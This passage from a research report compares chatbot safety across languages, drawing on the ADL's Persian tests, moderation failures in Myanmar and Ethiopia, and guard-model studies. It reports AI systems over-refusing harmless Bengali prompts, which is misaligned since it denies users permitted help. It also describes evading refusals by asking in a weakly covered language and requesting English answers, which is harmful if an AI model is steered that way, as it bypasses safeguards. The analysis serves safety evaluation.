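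One question was whether recent American behaviour had been "Jewlike", an adjective commonly used as an insult in Persian. Gemini's English answers always described the term as antisemitic, while its Persian answers mostly discussed strategy and national interests. Another question was whether Donald Trump was a puppet of the Jews. Grok answered in English that there was no credible evidence for this, but in one Persian answer it sai​d only that he wasn't a puppet "in the strictest sense".

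The ADL also found that the Persian answers were often out of date. Asked whether Americans were dying for Israel in the war, Gemini named the war and mentioned American casualties in English, but in Persian it described what might happen if a conflict broke out. ChatGPT gave nearly 300 links in its English answers and none in Persian. The chatbots may have searched the web less often for Persian questions, which would explain both the missing links and the old information. The ADL says the reason is unclear.

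The evidence about outdated answers is easier to accept than the evidence about antisemitism, because whether a war has started is a matter of fact. Whether an answer is too soft depends on the reader, and the ADL's researchers worked mostly from machine translations of the Persian, with a native speaker checking a sample of 20. They give no counts of good and bad answers, so the size of the gap is unknown. The total number of responses is also unclear, because the report mentions 800 but the design it describes would produce 640.

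Persian isn't one of the most neglected languages. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* classifies it as mid-resource, and governments had included it, as Farsi, in their second joint testing exercise a year earlier. That exercise used other models and didn't cover current events or antisemitism. A language can therefore count as covered even when the questions its speakers most need answered haven't been tested.

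Neither case properly tests health or crisis advice. The Hausa study involved poisonous products, not a range of medical questions, and the ADL asked about politics, not where to shelter or how to treat a wound.

Social media offers older and more serious examples. In 2018, an independent assessment commissioned by Facebook concluded that the company hadn't done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar. In 2023, Amnesty International reported that Meta's moderation systems had failed to deal with content targeting Tigrayans during the war in northern Ethiopia, while its algorithms spread that content. Sabadin and colleagues note that the company's systems served these communities' languages worst. The comparison with chatbots is loose because they don't spread posts to millions of people. But companies now use language models as moderators, and a model that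 can't recognise incitement in Tigrinya could repeat this failure.

### Harmless messages that get blocked

Over-refusal also harms users, and in some languages it may be the more common failure. Refusing to tell someone how to store pesticide safely does not protect them. If refusals are frequent, people may give up on the chatbot or switch to a language they know less well.

The most extreme figures come from filters based on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of k tokens, it is:

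perplexity = exp(−(1/k) × Σ log P(token | earlier tokens))

Some filters block prompts whose perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model rates the text, is above a threshold. If the model gives every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. These filters can catch attacks that add strings of apparent gibberish to a prompt, because the gibberish produces a very high perplexity. But a model trained on little Bengali also assigns high perplexity to ordinary Bengali. Mustafa and Wu report that such filters blocked 87.1% of harmless Bengali queries and 97.9% of harmless mixed-language queries in the CSRT study. These results cover one type of filter and don't show how often commercial chatbots block Bengali.

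Tests of other systems show smaller but consistent differences. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) compared refusals in English and Indic languages, and in all 20 comparisons models refused more harmless prompts in the Indic language. They refused 1.5% to 2.8% of harmless prompts in English. One model's odds of refusing a harmless prompt were 2.7 times as high in Bengali as in English, which would raise a 2% refusal rate to about 5%. The same model was less likely to refuse harmful prompts in Bengali, with odds 0.71 times those in English, so it gave Bengali speakers both less help and less protection.

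The script people use also matters. Many people type Bengali in Latin letters, and *BanglaShield* (2026) found that the guard model Llama Guard 3 flagged 19.8% of safe prompts written this way, compared with 1.0% in Bengali script. It caught about 63% of the most severe prompts in either script, but it caught more prompts in the next most severe category when they were in Latin letters.

Because most messages are harmless, wrongly blocking 19.8% of them would have a large effect. If 10 of every 10,000 messages in romanised Bengali were severe and the rest safe, the guard would catch about six of the ten and block nearly 2,000 harmless messages.

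Even with a filter made for Bengali, chatbots can refuse many permitted prompts. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) introduced such a filter, and when three chatbots used it, each refused 73.3% of the permitted prompts in dialect or colloquial Bengali. The published percentages imply that this was 11 of only 15 prompts, so the true rate could be much lower. The chatbots refused 43% to 47% of permitted prompts with noisy spelling.

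Sabadin and colleagues argue that systems both block harmless messages and miss harmful ones because they judge a message by its wording rather than by what it does. If they are right, making a filter stricter in a language it handles poorly will silence more people without reliably protecting them. Their own test gives this some support. None of the five systems separated harmful from harmless messages as well as native speakers did across 11 languages, and one system made both kinds of error most often in the same language. The other four did not, so the two errors don't always affect the same people.

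### Does weak ability limit misuse?

A model that barely knows a language may answer dangerous requests in it, but the answers may be useless. This is a serious objection to ranking languages by misuse risk using only the rate of unsafe responses. Instructions for a weapon have to be detailed and correct, and Lemofouet and colleagues note that models follow instructions less reliably in low-resource languages. Poor knowledge of a language increases the risk of harm to users, however, as the Hausa advice suggests, so the objection doesn't apply to that risk.

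The invented example changes once it includes the share of unsafe answers that would help an attacker. The last column shows what happens if the model gets better at Language C but no better at refusing unsafe requests in it.

| | Language A | Language B | Language C now | Language C later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers | 1% | 8% | 40% | 40% |
| Share of these that are useful | 95% | 70% | 10% | 50% |
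| Useful unsafe answers | 0.95% | 5.6% | 4% | 20% |

Language B is now the most attractive to an attacker. In general, the most dangerous languages would be those a model understands well but in which it doesn't reliably refuse harmful requests, not those with the highest unsafe-response rates.

A model's weak ability in a language also offers less protection than it appears to, because models usually understand a language better than they write it. An attacker can ask in the weak language and request the answer in English. One model in the governments' second joint exercise answered most Telugu prompts in English without being asked to. Scores from that exercise's hacking tests in Japanese and Korean would be better evidence, but the published summary omits them.

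The objection should weaken as models improve. Microsoft reports rising scores on a knowledge test in 14 languages other than English, including Bengali, Swahili and Yoruba. However, it averages the 14 scores, and most of the languages are well resourced, so the average could rise with little progress in Yoruba. Microsoft's detailed figures are for Japanese. On one exam, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 20 points lower in Japanese than in English in 2023, and GPT-4o scored nine points lower in 2024. On a harder exam in 2025, GPT-5 scored slightly higher in Japanese than in English. A gap can therefore close quickly, but Japanese has far more text than most languages.

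Refusals may improve as models become more capable. Leading closed models now show almost no safety gap between languages on MultiJail, so rising ability hasn't made the benchmark's low-resource languages an easy way around their refusals. But a study by Upadhayay and Behzadan, described by Lemofouet and colleagues, found that training a model on a new language can weaken its refusals even when all the training examples are harmless. In Sabadin and colleagues' test of filters, more capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and romanised Hindi, so the gap between the best and worst languages grew.

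For open models, weaker safeguards in some languages probably add little to the risk of deliberate misuse, since someone who can download a model can train it not to refuse in English. The risk is greater for closed models in languages where they perform well but nobody has tested their safety. Fast-growing languages such as Uzbek and Kazakh are reasonable candidates, but that is a guess based on their use rather than on tests of any model.

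### From test coverage to incidents

No study seems to have linked how well benchmarks cover a language to how often AI causes harm in it. More tests could plausibly lead to fewer incidents, because developers can fix the problems they find, but nobody has shown whether this happens or by how much. Mustafa and Wu say the benchmarks they reviewed provide little evidence of how they work in live moderation, especially the benchmarks most closely based on local culture.

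Existing incident records would be a poor basis for such a study. The OECD monitor classed the research about Iranians and people with weaker English as an incident, although it came from an experiment rather than a user complaint. A language that attracts more researchers and journalists will therefore tend to have more recorded incidents, even if its speakers are no worse off.

Under-reporting could hide a large difference in risk between languages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Language X has 100 million conversations and Language Y has 10 million, and that 100 people come to harm in each. Y is then ten times as dangerous per conversation. If half of the cases in X become public but only 5% of those in Y do, the records will contain 50 cases for X and five for Y. Both languages will appear equally safe, with one case per two million conversations.

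Public logs avoid this reporting problem but are too small to measure rare harms. WildChat has just over a million conversations, so a language with 1% of them has about 10,000. If one conversation in 10,000 led to a seriously harmful answer, researchers could expect to find one case in that language. Developers have far larger logs. They could ask native speakers to review a random sample in each language, then check whether the languages with the worst benchmark scores also had the most harmful answers.
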